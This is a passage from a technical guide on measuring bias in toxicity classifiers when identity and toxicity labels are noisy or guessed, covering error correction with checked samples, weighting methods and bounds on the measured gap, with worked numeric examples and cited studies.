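Random errors in the identity label also distort threshold-free scores. BPSN AUC, for example, compares toxic background comments with the group's non-toxic ones, and the errors put some of the group's toxic comments and some non-toxic background comments into those pairs.

Suppose the test set in the example also has 10,000 toxic comments, of which 1,000 mention the group, and that the true BPSN AUC is 0.70, a poor score. With the same recall and rate of wrong tags, 97.8% of the untagged toxic comments are truly background. An auditor who draws one untagged toxic comment and one tagged non-toxic comment will get the following mixture.

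| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | True AUC for such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic background, non-toxic group (the intended comparison) | 66.3% | 0.70 |
| Toxic background, non-toxic background | 31.5% | 0.95 |
| Toxic group, non-toxic group | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Toxic group, non-toxic background | 0.7% | 0.98 |

The average is 0.78, so the classifier looks noticeably better than it is. Almost all of the apparent improvement comes from the 31.5% of pairs that don't involve the group. If the labeller's mistakes are linked to the classifier's scores, this average is no longer valid, and the measured score can be too high or too low.

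### Linked errors in real data

Awasthi and colleagues tested seven models that predict gender from census data, in order to measure the gender gap in a separate model that predicts who has a high income. The true gap was −11.5 points.

| Gender model | Accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | −12.4 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | −14.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | −20.5 points |
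| Logistic regression, four features | 83.4% | −14.5 points |
| Logistic regression, five features | 83.4% | −13.5 points |
| Small neural network | 83.4% | −10.3 points |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | −12.0 points |

The least accurate gender model gave the best estimate of the gap, while a model less than a point behind the most accurate one nearly doubled it. Six of the seven models exaggerated the gap. Random errors can't exaggerate it, so the gender models' mistakes were probably linked to the income model's predictions. Such a link isn't surprising because both kinds of model used features such as marital status and occupation.

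The link can be much stronger. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags exactly the comments that contain a certain word, and a labeller tags those same comments as the group's. The measured gap is then 100 points, even if the group's comments contain the word no more often than anyone else's and the true gap is zero. Awasthi and colleagues proved that the most accurate labeller possible can produce this result.

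Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) separated the two effects in a study of car insurance, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They took the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when registering, and assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age, gender and postcode. They then used software to guess each voter's race from name and address. The table shows how much higher each group's premiums were than those of white voters, in dollars a month.

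| Group | With reported race | After blending alone | With guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

For the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race, so the software's mistakes could mix the groups but couldn't be related to premium differences within a race. Of the voters the software called Black, 73.9% were Black, 21.6% were white and the rest belonged to other groups, which puts their average $2.08 above the average for white voters. The voters it called white included enough people from other groups to raise their average by $0.37. The difference, $1.71, is the column's figure for Black voters.

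With the real premiums, the measured gap for Black voters grew to $3.42, above the true $2.66. The software made more mistakes in postcodes where one race predominates, and premiums depend on the postcode. A white voter in a mostly Black area with high premiums is likely to be labelled "Black", and a Black voter in a mostly white area with low premiums is likely to be labelled "white". Both mistakes widen the measured gap. The overestimate remained after adjusting for age, gender, and each postcode's income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gap was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with guessed race. For Asian and Hispanic voters, blending had the stronger effect, and their unadjusted gaps came out too small.

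Guessing identity from dialect scores or names could produce the same pattern in text moderation, so an auditor who finds a larger gap for one guessed group than for another can't assume that the true gaps have the same order.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Many labellers give a probability, such as a 70% chance that the writer is Black. Auditors usually turn this into a yes or no, called a hard label, and often discard the uncertain cases. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared hard labels with an estimate that keeps the probabilities. For moderation, the weighted estimate of a group's flag rate is:

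weighted rate = (sum of the probabilities of the flagged comments) ÷ (sum of the probabilities of all comments)

A flagged comment with a 0.7 probability of belonging to the group adds 0.7 to the group's flag count and 0.3 to the background's. LinkedIn uses similar weights to check whether its ranking systems treat members of different races alike.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loan example. Two neighbourhoods each have 100 applicants. In the rich one, 70 belong to race a and 30 to race b, and in the poor one the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of race a and 30% of race b, a true gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the neighbourhoods and assigns everyone to the local majority will conclude that the lender approves all of race a and none of race b, a gap of 100 points.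 If the auditor instead counts each applicant from the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of race a and 0.3 of race b, and reverses the weights for the poor one, the estimated gap is 40 points.

In another example, the lender slightly favours race b within each neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Race a | Race b |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70 applicants, 70% approved | 30 applicants, 80% approved |
| Poor | 30 applicants, 20% approved | 70 applicants, 30% approved |

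The lender approves 55% of race a and 45% of race b, a gap of 10 points. Hard labels give a measured gap of 46 points. Weights give 18.4 points, which is closer but still too large, because weighting assumes the lender treats neighbours of different races alike.

The weighted estimate's error has a simple formula. As the sample grows, it approaches:

weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance between group membership and approval, among people about whom the labeller has the same information) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

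If a share s of a neighbourhood's residents belong to the group, and their approval rate is d points higher than the other residents', the covariance there is s × (1 − s) × d. For race a in the example, that is 0.7 × 0.3 × −10 = −2.1 points in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by race a's share of one half and changing the sign gives +4.2, so the weighted rate for race a is 59.2% instead of 55%. Race b's weighted rate is 4.2 points too low. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) prints the formula without the minus sign, but the example shows it needs one.

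The sign shows which way the estimate errs. If a lender rejects Black applicants more often than white neighbours with the same surname, the weighted estimate of the gap is too small. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that the method therefore understates discrimination when race itself affects the decision.

Real mortgage data show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million American applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicant's race, set those records aside, and inferred race only from the racial make-up of each census tract. Hard labels exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weights understated them, because in most places lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

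Raising the cutoff for assigning a hard label from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and exaggerated the gap further. The applicants who still had a label came from the most segregated places, which also differ most in income. An auditor who keeps only a labeller's confident guesses about comments may make the same mistake, because the most confident guesses tend to be about the most stereotypical comments.

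### When weighting works

The covariance in the formula is zero if group membership makes no difference to the outcome among people about whom the labeller has the same information. Chen and colleagues note that this condition always holds when a model makes the decision and the labeller has all of the model's inputs. For example, a toxicity classifier whose only input is the text gives identical comments the same score, whoever wrote them. If the labeller bases its probability of group membership on the full text, and that probability is right for each text, the weighted estimate of the flag rates is unbiased.

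Both conditions are hard to meet. A labeller that guesses race from surnames doesn't use the text that the classifier uses. Suppose that Black authors write 50% of the posts under one surname and 10% of those under another, equally common surname, and white authors write the rest. The classifier flags 20% of Black authors' posts and 10% of white authors' posts, whatever their surname, so the true gap is 10 points. Weighting each post by the probability that its author is Black or white gives flag rates of 14.3% and 12.4%, a gap of 1.9 points. The measured gap is smaller because surnames are a poor guide to what people write.

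A labeller that reads the text can still discard too much of the information in it. Suppose a language model gives each of 1,000 comments a 0.3 probability of mentioning the group, and 300 of them do, so the probability is right on average. If 45% of the flagged comments mention the group but only 25% of the unflagged ones do, weighting by these probabilities will understate how often the classifier flags comments that mention the group. The probabilities have to be right on average for flagged and unflagged comments separately.

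False-positive rates are calculated only from non-toxic comments, so the probabilities also have to be right among those comments. A labeller trained on all comments may overestimate the probability for non-toxic ones if the group appears more often in toxic comments with similar wording.

When the label is the author's identity, no labeller can solve this problem by reading the text more carefully. Suppose 100 posts consist of the same greeting with a reclaimed slur. Group members wrote 50 of them, which are harmless, and outsiders wrote the other 50, which are abusive. The classifier flags all 100. For each post, a labeller that sees only the text correctly gives a 0.5 probability that a group member wrote it. Group members wrote all 50 false positives, but weighting by these probabilities assigns 25 of them to the background.

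Suppose the group wrote 950 other harmless posts and the background wrote 1,000, the classifier flags 4% of each set, and the auditor knows who wrote these posts.

| | Group | Background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True false-positive rate | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 4.8 points |
| Weighted estimate | 63 of 975 (6.5%) | 65 of 1,025 (6.3%) | 0.1 points |

Fifty posts are enough to make almost the whole measured gap disappear, even though the labeller's probabilities are perfect for every text. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves the general problem for the share of harmless comments that a classifier correctly passes (100% minus the false-positive rate). Populations with different true gaps in this share can produce identical data about proxies, toxicity and flags, so a larger sample doesn't help. Weighting does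 work if the toxicity label depends only on the text, as when raters judge a comment without knowing its author, but it then measures only how the classifier departs from those raters.

### A guessed topic

Auditors sometimes compare groups within one topic to rule out the topic as the cause of a gap. For example, comments that mention Muslims may be more common under news stories about terrorism, where a classifier may flag more comments of every kind. Auditors often have to use a model to guess which comments are on the topic.

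Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) use toxicity classifiers as their main example of this problem in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*. They assume that the group labels are correct but some topic labels are wrong. If the topic labels have at least 90% precision and recall within each group, the measured gap is wrong by at most 20 points.

For each group, the guessed topic set differs from the true one only in the comments the topic model missed, at most 10% of the true set, and those it wrongly included, at most 10% of the guessed set. The group's flag rate can therefore be wrong by at most 10 points. If the two groups' errors go in opposite directions, the gap can be wrong by up to 20 points.

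An error limit of 20 points is useless for a gap of 15. It is also very pessimistic, because an error of 10 points in one group's rate requires the classifier to flag every comment that the topic model wrongly included and none that it missed. Prost and colleagues simulated the errors with flag rates drawn at random between 0% and 100%, and 95% of the errors were below about half the limit. Even half the limit is probably too pessimistic for harmless comments, since classifiers don't flag as many as 80% of them on any ordinary topic.

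They therefore derived a tighter limit from five quantities:

- a, the largest shortfall from 100% in the topic label's precision or recall in either group
- d, the largest difference between precision and recall within a group
- e, the largest difference between the groups in precision or in recall
- u, the largest difference between the flag rates of missed and wrongly included comments within a group
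- v, the amount by which the groups' patterns of flag rates differ, after allowing for one group having higher rates throughout

The measured gap is then wrong by at most 2 × (the smallest of a, d and e) + v × (2a + d) + u × e. The published formula ends in u × d, but the steps of the proof lead to u × e. If a is 0.10, d is 0.02, e is 0.03, and u and v are both 0.2, the limit is 9 points instead of 20. Errors that are similar in both groups mostly cancel, so a topic model that is equally good for each group is more useful to an auditor than one that is excellent for the background and mediocre for the group.

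These limits don't apply to wrong identity labels. A topic mistake wrongly adds or removes a comment without changing its group. An identity mistake moves a comment from one side of the comparison to the other, which Prost and colleagues explain makes the sources of error hard to separate.

### Toxicity labels that treat groups differently

Prost and colleagues point out that the analysis applies to wrong toxicity labels. The false-positive gap compares groups within the non-toxic comments, so "non-toxic" takes the place of the topic, and a labeling mistake adds a comment to that set or removes one from it.

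Toxicity labels that are too harsh on a group make the measured gap too small, as in the earlier example of raters who marked harmless comments as toxic, and labels that are too lenient make it too large. Suppose the identity labels for all 100,000 comments and the toxicity labels for the background are correct. The table shows two ways the group's toxicity labels could be wrong.

| Toxicity labels for the group | Comments labelled non-toxic | Flagged | Measured gap |
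|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 15 points |
| Too harsh: 400 harmless comments labelled toxic, 300 of them flagged | 4,600 | 700 (15.2%) | 10.2 points |
| Too lenient: 500 toxic comments labelled harmless, 400 of them flagged | 5,500 | 1,400 (25.5%) | 20.5 points |

In the last row, the classifier correctly caught 400 abusive comments, and the audit counts them as its mistakes.

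Labels made by models are likely to have such errors. In *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) trained models to imitate the human toxicity ratings in Civil Comments and used them to label about 880,000 other comments. The models' labels agreed with the human ones about 95% of the time, but the models' accuracy and the share of comments they labeled toxic differed between identity groups. Even an average error of 5% is large here, because the background's false-positive rate in the example is also 5%.

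The researchers then trained classifiers on different mixtures of human and machine labels. In every case, a harmless comment that mentioned an identity group had about a 68% chance of scoring higher than a harmless one that didn't, compared with 50% for an unbiased classifier. The classifier trained only on human labels did slightly better, but the range was just 67.7% to 68.2%, so the machine labels added little bias. Machine labels would do more harm if they were used to evaluate a classifier. If the classifier and the labeller both overreact to the word "gay", they will produce the same false positives, which will be counted as correct.

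Current language models also judge groups by different standards. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, rate social media comments with a ten-question hatefulness survey that thousands of people had already used. All nine were more likely than the median person to call a comment hateful. Across 33 models, the more capable ones were less likely to do so than the less capable ones.

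The researchers took 5,990 comments on whose target at least 75% of human raters had agreed, and estimated how far each model departed from its usual strictness for each of 14 groups. The difference was statistically significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. Every model classified comments targeting Muslims as hateful more readily than its usual strictness would predict, and most did the same for comments targeting Jewish people. The models generally classified comments targeting gay people as hateful less readily. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models tended to do so less readily and the less capable ones more readily.

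The study measured ratings of hatefulness, not mistakes on harmless comments, so it doesn't show how much this would change a false-positive gap. It does suggest that an audit using toxicity labels from these models could understate the gap for Muslims and overstate it for gay people. For Black people, replacing an older labeling model with a newer one could change the audit from understating the gap to overstating it, even if the toxicity classifier and the comments stayed the same.

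## Correcting the estimate with a small checked sample

An auditor can estimate how often the identity labels are wrong from a checked sample, a small set of comments whose identity labels people have carefully verified. The auditor can then try to correct the measured gap, most simply by dividing it by the shrinkage factor, the multiplier in the shrinkage rule. As cases A to C showed, this recovers the true gap only if the labelling errors are random, and the label's overall precision and recall aren't enough to tell whether they are.

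### Where dividing works

Awasthi and colleagues tried the division on data about 2,883 English and German players from the football video game FIFA 20. One model predicted from a player's age and rating whether he earned more than the median wage, and another predicted his nationality from his name. The second model misclassified about a quarter of the players. Its mistakes were close to random, because a name gives little information about age or rating once nationality and wage are known.

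On average, the wage model recognised well-paid players of one nationality 14 points more often than those of the other. With guessed nationalities, the measured gap was off by 8.3 points on average. Dividing that gap by a factor estimated from 100 checked players cut the error to 5.4 points, and using 250 checked players cut it to 4.6. Measuring the gap on the 100 checked players alone gave an error of 8.4 points, about the same as using the guesses alone.

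The same correction failed on the census data, where the gender model's errors were linked to the income model's. With samples of up to 1,000 checked people, the uncorrected gap was closer to the truth than the corrected one.

Even when errors are random, the most accurate labeller may not be the best one to correct, because uneven errors can distort the gap less, as Awasthi and colleagues found. Suppose the identity group and the background each make up half the comments, and a labeller is wrong about 20% of all comments. If its mistakes fall equally on both groups, the shrinkage factor is 0.60. If it misses 40% of the identity group's comments but never tags a background comment, the factor is 0.71, because only the untagged set mixes the two groups. A labeller with this second error pattern that is wrong about 22% of comments still has a factor of 0.69, so it distorts the gap less than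 the more accurate labeller with even errors.

### Errors among the flagged comments

Linked errors are correctable if the auditor measures them separately for flagged and unflagged comments. In case C of the invented example, the labeller finds 40% of the flagged mentions and 90% of the unflagged ones, and it wrongly tags 2% of the other comments in both sets. For each set, the auditor can work backwards from the number of tags:

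mentions = (tagged comments − wrong-tag rate × all comments) ÷ (recall − wrong-tag rate)

The classifier flagged 5,750 comments, of which the labeller tagged 495, giving (495 − 115) ÷ 0.38 = 1,000 mentions. It passed 94,250 comments, of which the labeller tagged 5,405, giving (5,405 − 1,885) ÷ 0.88 = 4,000 mentions. The group's false-positive rate is therefore 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%. The background's rate is 4,750 out of 95,000, or 5%, so the gap is 15 percentage points.

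The calculation needs only the number of mentions in each set, so it doesn't matter which comments have the wrong label. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for medical algorithms. The error in a group's measured rate depends on the label's average error among the flagged cases and among the rest. In case C the label undercounts the group by 505 among the flagged comments and overcounts it by 1,405 among the others, and both errors push the group's measured rate down.

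The checked sample therefore has to include the classifier's decisions. Awasthi and colleagues show that an auditor may be unable to tell a gap of zero from one of 100 points without some cases that include the true group, the true answer and the model's output. An auditor of Perspective also has to save its scores before it shuts down, because comments checked afterwards will otherwise have no decision.

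*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* reaches a similar conclusion from simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 items, 100 to 400 of them checked by people. In one simulation, an automatic labeller was right 74% of the time, but its mistakes depended on the outcome under study, and the uncorrected result had the wrong sign. In an audit, that outcome would be whether the classifier flagged the comment. Two of the four correction methods recovered the right answer, both of which used the outcome to infer the true labels. A method based only on summary error rates failed. Of the 48 published studies the paper reviews that used automatic text labels, one corrected for their errors.

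### What checking costs

To estimate a false-positive rate of 20% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.03² = 683 non-toxic comments from the group. If 5% of comments mention the group, readers have to check about 13,700 random comments to find that many.

Reading only tagged comments takes far less work. About 68% of them are real mentions, so about 1,000 are enough to find the 683 needed. But this measures the rate only for mentions that the labeller found. That rate is 24% in case B and 10% in case C. The labeller misses a fifth of the group, and only about one in 94 untagged comments is a missed mention. Readers would have to go through about 12,900 untagged comments to find 137 missed mentions, their proportional share of the 683.

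Showing that a gap exists at all takes fewer comments than measuring it precisely. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, derives the number from Bernstein's inequality, a bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. For 95% confidence it is:

examples needed = 3.69 × (2 × variance + 2 × gap ÷ (3 × smaller group's share)) ÷ gap²

The variance measures how much the estimate of the gap differs from one example to the next. Ethayarajh describes a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Supporting the claim that it is biased would take 11,903 examples. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for measuring this bias, had 3,160, which could support such a claim only if the gap were at least 9.75 points.

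The figure of 11,903 is pessimistic, because Ethayarajh assumed the largest variance possible. If the program's error rates were 20% and 15%, the same formula would give about 2,200. For the invented example, with rates of 20% and 5% and a group share of 5%, it gives a sample of about 1,650 random non-toxic comments, about 80 of them from the group.

Ethayarajh tested the method on sentence pairs from ten genres, such as fiction and travel writing, but not on identity groups. The test measured how much more often annotators disagreed about one genre than about the rest. The 95% interval contained the true difference every time, even with 100 examples. A 95% interval should miss 5% of the time, so these intervals were wider than necessary.

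Estimates for small groups remain imprecise whatever the formula. With 50 checked comments from a group, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect given a group's size, so that the audit doesn't present a lack of data as a lack of bias.

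### Drawing from four piles

An auditor can avoid most of this cost by reading more heavily where the labeller's mistakes do the most damage:

1. Run the identity labeller and the toxicity classifier on every comment, and sort the comments into four piles by whether they are tagged and whether they are flagged.
2. Draw comments at random from each pile, and record how many the pile held and how many were drawn.
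3. Have people judge whether each drawn comment mentions the group and whether it is toxic, following the same rules as when they check a labeller.
4. Multiply each pile's findings by its size divided by the number checked, add up the piles, and calculate the gap.
5. Redraw the checked comments at random within each pile, with repeats, a thousand or more times. Recalculate the gap each time and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

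The table shows one possible outcome for case C, with 1,500 comments checked.

| Pile | Comments | Checked | Mentions found | Estimated mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged and flagged | 495 | 100 | 81 | 401 |
| Untagged and flagged | 5,255 | 600 | 69 | 604 |
| Tagged, not flagged | 5,405 | 250 | 167 | 3,611 |
| Untagged, not flagged | 88,845 | 550 | 3 | 485 |

The corrected estimate is 1,005 flagged mentions out of about 5,100, a false-positive rate of 19.7%. The background's rate is 5.0%, so the estimated gap is 14.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 18. The uncorrected gap was 2.8 points. If the auditor had drawn all 1,500 comments at random, only about 75 would have mentioned the group, and the margin of error on its rate would have been about 9 points either way.

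The largest pile needs little reading because mentions that were neither tagged nor flagged affect only the size of the group, not the number of false positives. If the readers had found no mentions there instead of three, the estimated gap would have been 16.8 points, and with six it would have been 13.0. But wrongly seeing a mention in one comment out of 200 would add about 440 false mentions to the total, so having two readers for each comment matters most in that pile. Researchers have started to work on checked samples that contain errors, as in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026).

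The table also assumes that the auditor already knows which comments are harmless. Otherwise the flagged comments include real abuse too. If the site also has 10,000 toxic comments and the classifier catches 75% of them, only 43% of the flagged comments are harmless, and readers have to judge about 1,600 to get the 700 in the table. The auditor can use the toxic ones to estimate the false-negative gap.

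### Using the labeller's guesses

Design-based supervised learning refines this by correcting a labeller's guess for every comment. The label to correct here is whether a comment is harmless and mentions the group. For a comment that people have checked:

corrected label = guess + (verified label − guess) ÷ chance of being checked

Each unchecked comment keeps the labeller's guess as its label. Suppose the labeller gives a comment a 0.1 probability of being a harmless mention of the group, the comment had a 1 in 50 chance of being checked, and readers find that it is a harmless mention. Its corrected label is 0.1 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.1. That value makes no sense for a single comment, but it makes up for about 49 similar mentions that went unchecked. To estimate the group's false-positive rate, the auditor adds up the corrected labels of the flagged comments and divides by the sum for all comments.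 As Baumann and colleagues explain, this works whatever pattern the labeller's errors follow, provided that every comment has a known chance above zero of being checked.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference, which calculates a result from the machine labels and then subtracts the error measured on the checked sample. They used four collections of text, including German tweets labelled for offensiveness, and four labelling models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, both methods came closer to the truth than the checked texts alone, and design-based supervised learning came closest. On a collection of misinformation, however, design-based supervised learning did worse than the checked texts alone, and the researchers couldn't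 explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 checked texts. This is the most relevant test on text, but it used machine labels only for the outcome, not for the group.

Readers can also concentrate on comments the labeller is unsure about. When Awasthi and colleagues did this with the census data, they needed far fewer checks than with random sampling. But their procedure always picks the least certain cases in each batch, so a mention that the labeller confidently overlooks has almost no chance of being checked. Confidence-driven inference, which Baumann and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. Readers still check uncertain items more often, but the calculation accounts for each item's chance of being checked.

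### Estimating shares instead of labelling people

The gap depends only on how many of the group's comments are in each pile, so an auditor can estimate the group's share of each pile directly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) proposes this mainly for author identity, where a file of guesses about individuals is itself a risk. The auditor needs a small set of people who have stated their identity, such as survey respondents, and uses it to estimate the group's share among the people a model accepts and among those it rejects. Fabris and colleagues found two methods that measured the gap accurately but were poor at guessing any one person's group.

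The researchers ran more than 700,000 estimates on three sets of personal records. The table shows the average error, in points, for two of them, which are the census data and COMPAS, a set of records of American defendants. "Same mix" means the small set and the full data had the same group proportions. "Changed mix" means the researchers varied the group's share in the full data.

| Method | Census, same mix | Census, changed mix | COMPAS, same mix | COMPAS, changed mix |
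|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count yes-or-no labels | 12.0 | 38.2 | 35.3 | 54.1 |
| Add up probabilities | 1.2 | 29.9 | 3.0 | 33.7 |
| Correct the count by known error rates | 8.3 | 10.3 | 38.1 | 49.5 |
| Adjust the probabilities repeatedly | 2.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 16.9 |

The method in the last row averages the labeller's probabilities to estimate the group's share, adjusts each probability to fit that share, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. Adding up the probabilities once is better if the small set represents the full data. Survey respondents seldom represent a whole site, so repeated adjustment is the safer choice for author identity. But an average error of 17 points would be large enough to hide most of the gaps that Sap and colleagues measured between Black and white authors.

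Correcting by known error rates uses the same backwards calculation that gave the exact answer in case C, but it does badly here because it is very sensitive to small mistakes in those rates. In the invented example, a checked sample that put the wrong-tag rate at 3% instead of 2% would lower the estimated number of mentions from 5,000 to about 3,800. For a group with 500 mentions, the same mistake would give an estimate of about minus 800. When Fabris and colleagues had only 1,000 labelled people and a skewed mix, some of the method's estimates had the largest possible error.

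The experiments did not use text. They measured gaps in the share of people a model accepts, but the same arithmetic applies to false-positive gaps if the auditor also knows which comments are harmless.

### When the toxicity labels are missing

Sometimes the auditor knows the identities but not which comments are toxic, for instance after a survey in which users stated their race. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) studies a similar problem with a classifier that looks for depression in hospital discharge summaries. The researchers knew every patient's race, but they had verified diagnoses for only 872 patients and none for another 28,766.

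They used the 872 patients to model, separately for each racial group, how the true diagnosis depends on the classifier's score and facts such as age and insurance. They then filled in the missing diagnoses with the model's probabilities and calculated the error rates from the 28,766 patients. This reduced the variance of the gaps by at least 43.5%, about as much as verifying 670 more patients would have. They found no statistically significant difference between white and non-white patients.

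The estimate stays sound even if the model is wrong, because Gao and Gronsbell include the classifier's score and its yes-or-no decision among the model's inputs. The fitting procedure then makes the model's errors cancel out among the flagged patients and, separately, among the others. Gao and Gronsbell compared their method with an older one that requires the scores to follow a particular statistical pattern. In a simulation without that pattern, the older method's 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 verified cases, and less than 40% with 1,000, because the extra cases narrowed the intervals around a wrong value.

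### Three weak labellers and no readers

In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) use three identity labellers instead of a checked sample, and work out the labellers' error rates from how often they agree. Three yes-or-no labellers can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 100%, so they give seven independent numbers. The unknowns are the group's share and two error rates for each labeller, which also makes seven. Two labellers would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

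The labellers can be poor, as long as they do better than chance, but their mistakes must be independent of one another within each true group, which is hard to achieve. On COMPAS, Zhu and colleagues used three programs that guess race from names and are right 69% of the time on average. All three read the same names, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. The uncorrected gap in predicted reoffending was off by 41% to 51% of its true size, depending on the audited model, and the correction reduced this to between 11% and 31%. But this version assumes that the labellers' error rates are the same whatever the audited model predicts. When Zhu and colleagues let the rates differ, as is necessary if the errors are linked to the model's predictions, the result was off by 15% to 45%, and for two of the seven models it was slightly worse than no correction.

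The correction that allows for linked errors did better on photographs of celebrities. With gender labels that were right only 58% of the time, it reduced the error from 78% of the true gap to 20%. However, the researchers simulated two of the three labellers in that test and added the noise themselves, so the mistakes were independent by design.

If three labellers miss the same mentions, the method will treat their agreement as proof that they missed nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest a statistical test of whether the labellers' answers are independent, but any three competent labellers will tend to agree because they are often right. To find out whether their mistakes are independent, the auditor has to know the true labels of some comments, and so still needs the checked sample that the method was meant to replace.

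## Setting limits on the gap when no checked sample exists

A checked sample is useful because the auditor knows both the true identity and the classifier's decision for each comment. Sometimes no such sample exists. For example, a vendor may publish its labeller's precision and recall but not the comments used to measure them, or a polling company may know its panel members' surnames and religions but not what they post.

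The auditor then has two separate datasets. One shows how the proxy label relates to identity, and the other shows how it relates to the classifier's flags. (If the first dataset includes the text of the comments and the classifier still runs, the auditor should run it on them, which turns them into a checked sample.)

### Many gaps fit the same counts

In case A of the invented example, the auditor learns from the first dataset that 4,000 of the 5,900 tagged comments mention the group, as do 1,000 of the 94,100 untagged ones. The second dataset shows that the classifier flagged 895 of the tagged comments and 4,855 of the untagged ones. Neither dataset shows which flagged comments mention the group.

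The 895 flagged comments in the tagged set could all be real mentions, or they could all be wrongly tagged, since the set contains 1,900 wrongly tagged comments. In the untagged set, the classifier could have flagged all 1,000 missed mentions or none of them.

| | Flagged mentions | Group's rate | Background's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible | 0 | 0% | 6.1% | −6.1 points |
| No gap | about 288 | 5.75% | 5.75% | 0 |
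| The truth in case A | 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Most possible | 1,895 | 37.9% | 4.1% | 33.8 points |

Every row is consistent with both datasets, as is every number of flagged mentions between 0 and 1,895. Collecting ten times as many comments would multiply all the counts by ten but leave the range of possible gaps unchanged.

The same count works for any label. Within each set, the number of flagged mentions is at most the number of flagged comments or the number of mentions, whichever is smaller. It is at least flagged comments + mentions − all comments in the set, or zero if that is negative. These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

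Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that one dataset linking a proxy to identity and another linking it to the classifier's decisions fit more than one gap if comments with the same proxy value can differ both in identity and in how the classifier treats them. Their formulas give the narrowest range that the data justify, so an auditor who reports a narrower one has added an assumption. They call any single estimate from such data spurious. American regulators have still relied on such estimates, as when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau guessed borrowers' race from surnames and addresses in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank.

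The middle of the range can be far from the true gap in any one audit. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) tested a similar estimate in *Beyond Internal Data*. They simulated 25,000 audits, listed thousands of populations that fitted each pair of datasets, and averaged the gaps in those populations. The range always contained the true gap. The average was typically off by about 15 points in a single simulation, although the errors almost cancelled out over all the simulations.

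### Better labels narrow the range

An auditor who can't see identity and flags together can still look for a better identity label. The table keeps the classifier from case A, which flags 20% of the group's harmless comments and 5% of other harmless comments, and changes only the labeller. The labeller's errors are random throughout, but the auditor doesn't know that.

| Labeller | Range for the gap |
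|---|---|
| Recall 80%, precision 68% (case A) | −6.1 to 33.8 points |
| Recall 100%, precision 72% | −6.1 to 17.0 points |
| Recall 80%, precision 100% | 10.8 to 31.8 points |
| Recall 95%, precision 95% | 8.9 to 19.5 points |

Finding the missed mentions lowers the upper limit, because the auditor no longer has to allow for the possibility that the classifier flagged them all. Removing wrong tags raises the lower limit, but only once the flagged comments in the tagged set outnumber the wrong tags. Until then, the wrongly tagged comments could account for every flag. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether a gap exists is therefore better off with a short, strict word list than a broad one.

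These ranges depend on the labeller being as accurate on the site as it was in the first dataset. Kallus and colleagues assume that the group's share of comments with a given proxy value is the same in both. That is doubtful for comments, since "black" refers to people more often on a politics site than on a cooking site. If the labeller in case A had missed 2,000 mentions instead of 1,000, the upper limit would be 45.2 points instead of 33.8.

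Information that predicts the classifier's decisions also narrows the range. Suppose both datasets record whether a comment contains a swear word. Of the 94,100 untagged comments, 10,000 contain one, and the classifier flagged 4,500 of those and 355 of the rest. If 900 of the 1,000 missed mentions contain no swear word, the classifier can have flagged at most 355 of those 900 and all of the other 100, so the upper limit on the gap falls from 33.8 points to 22.4.

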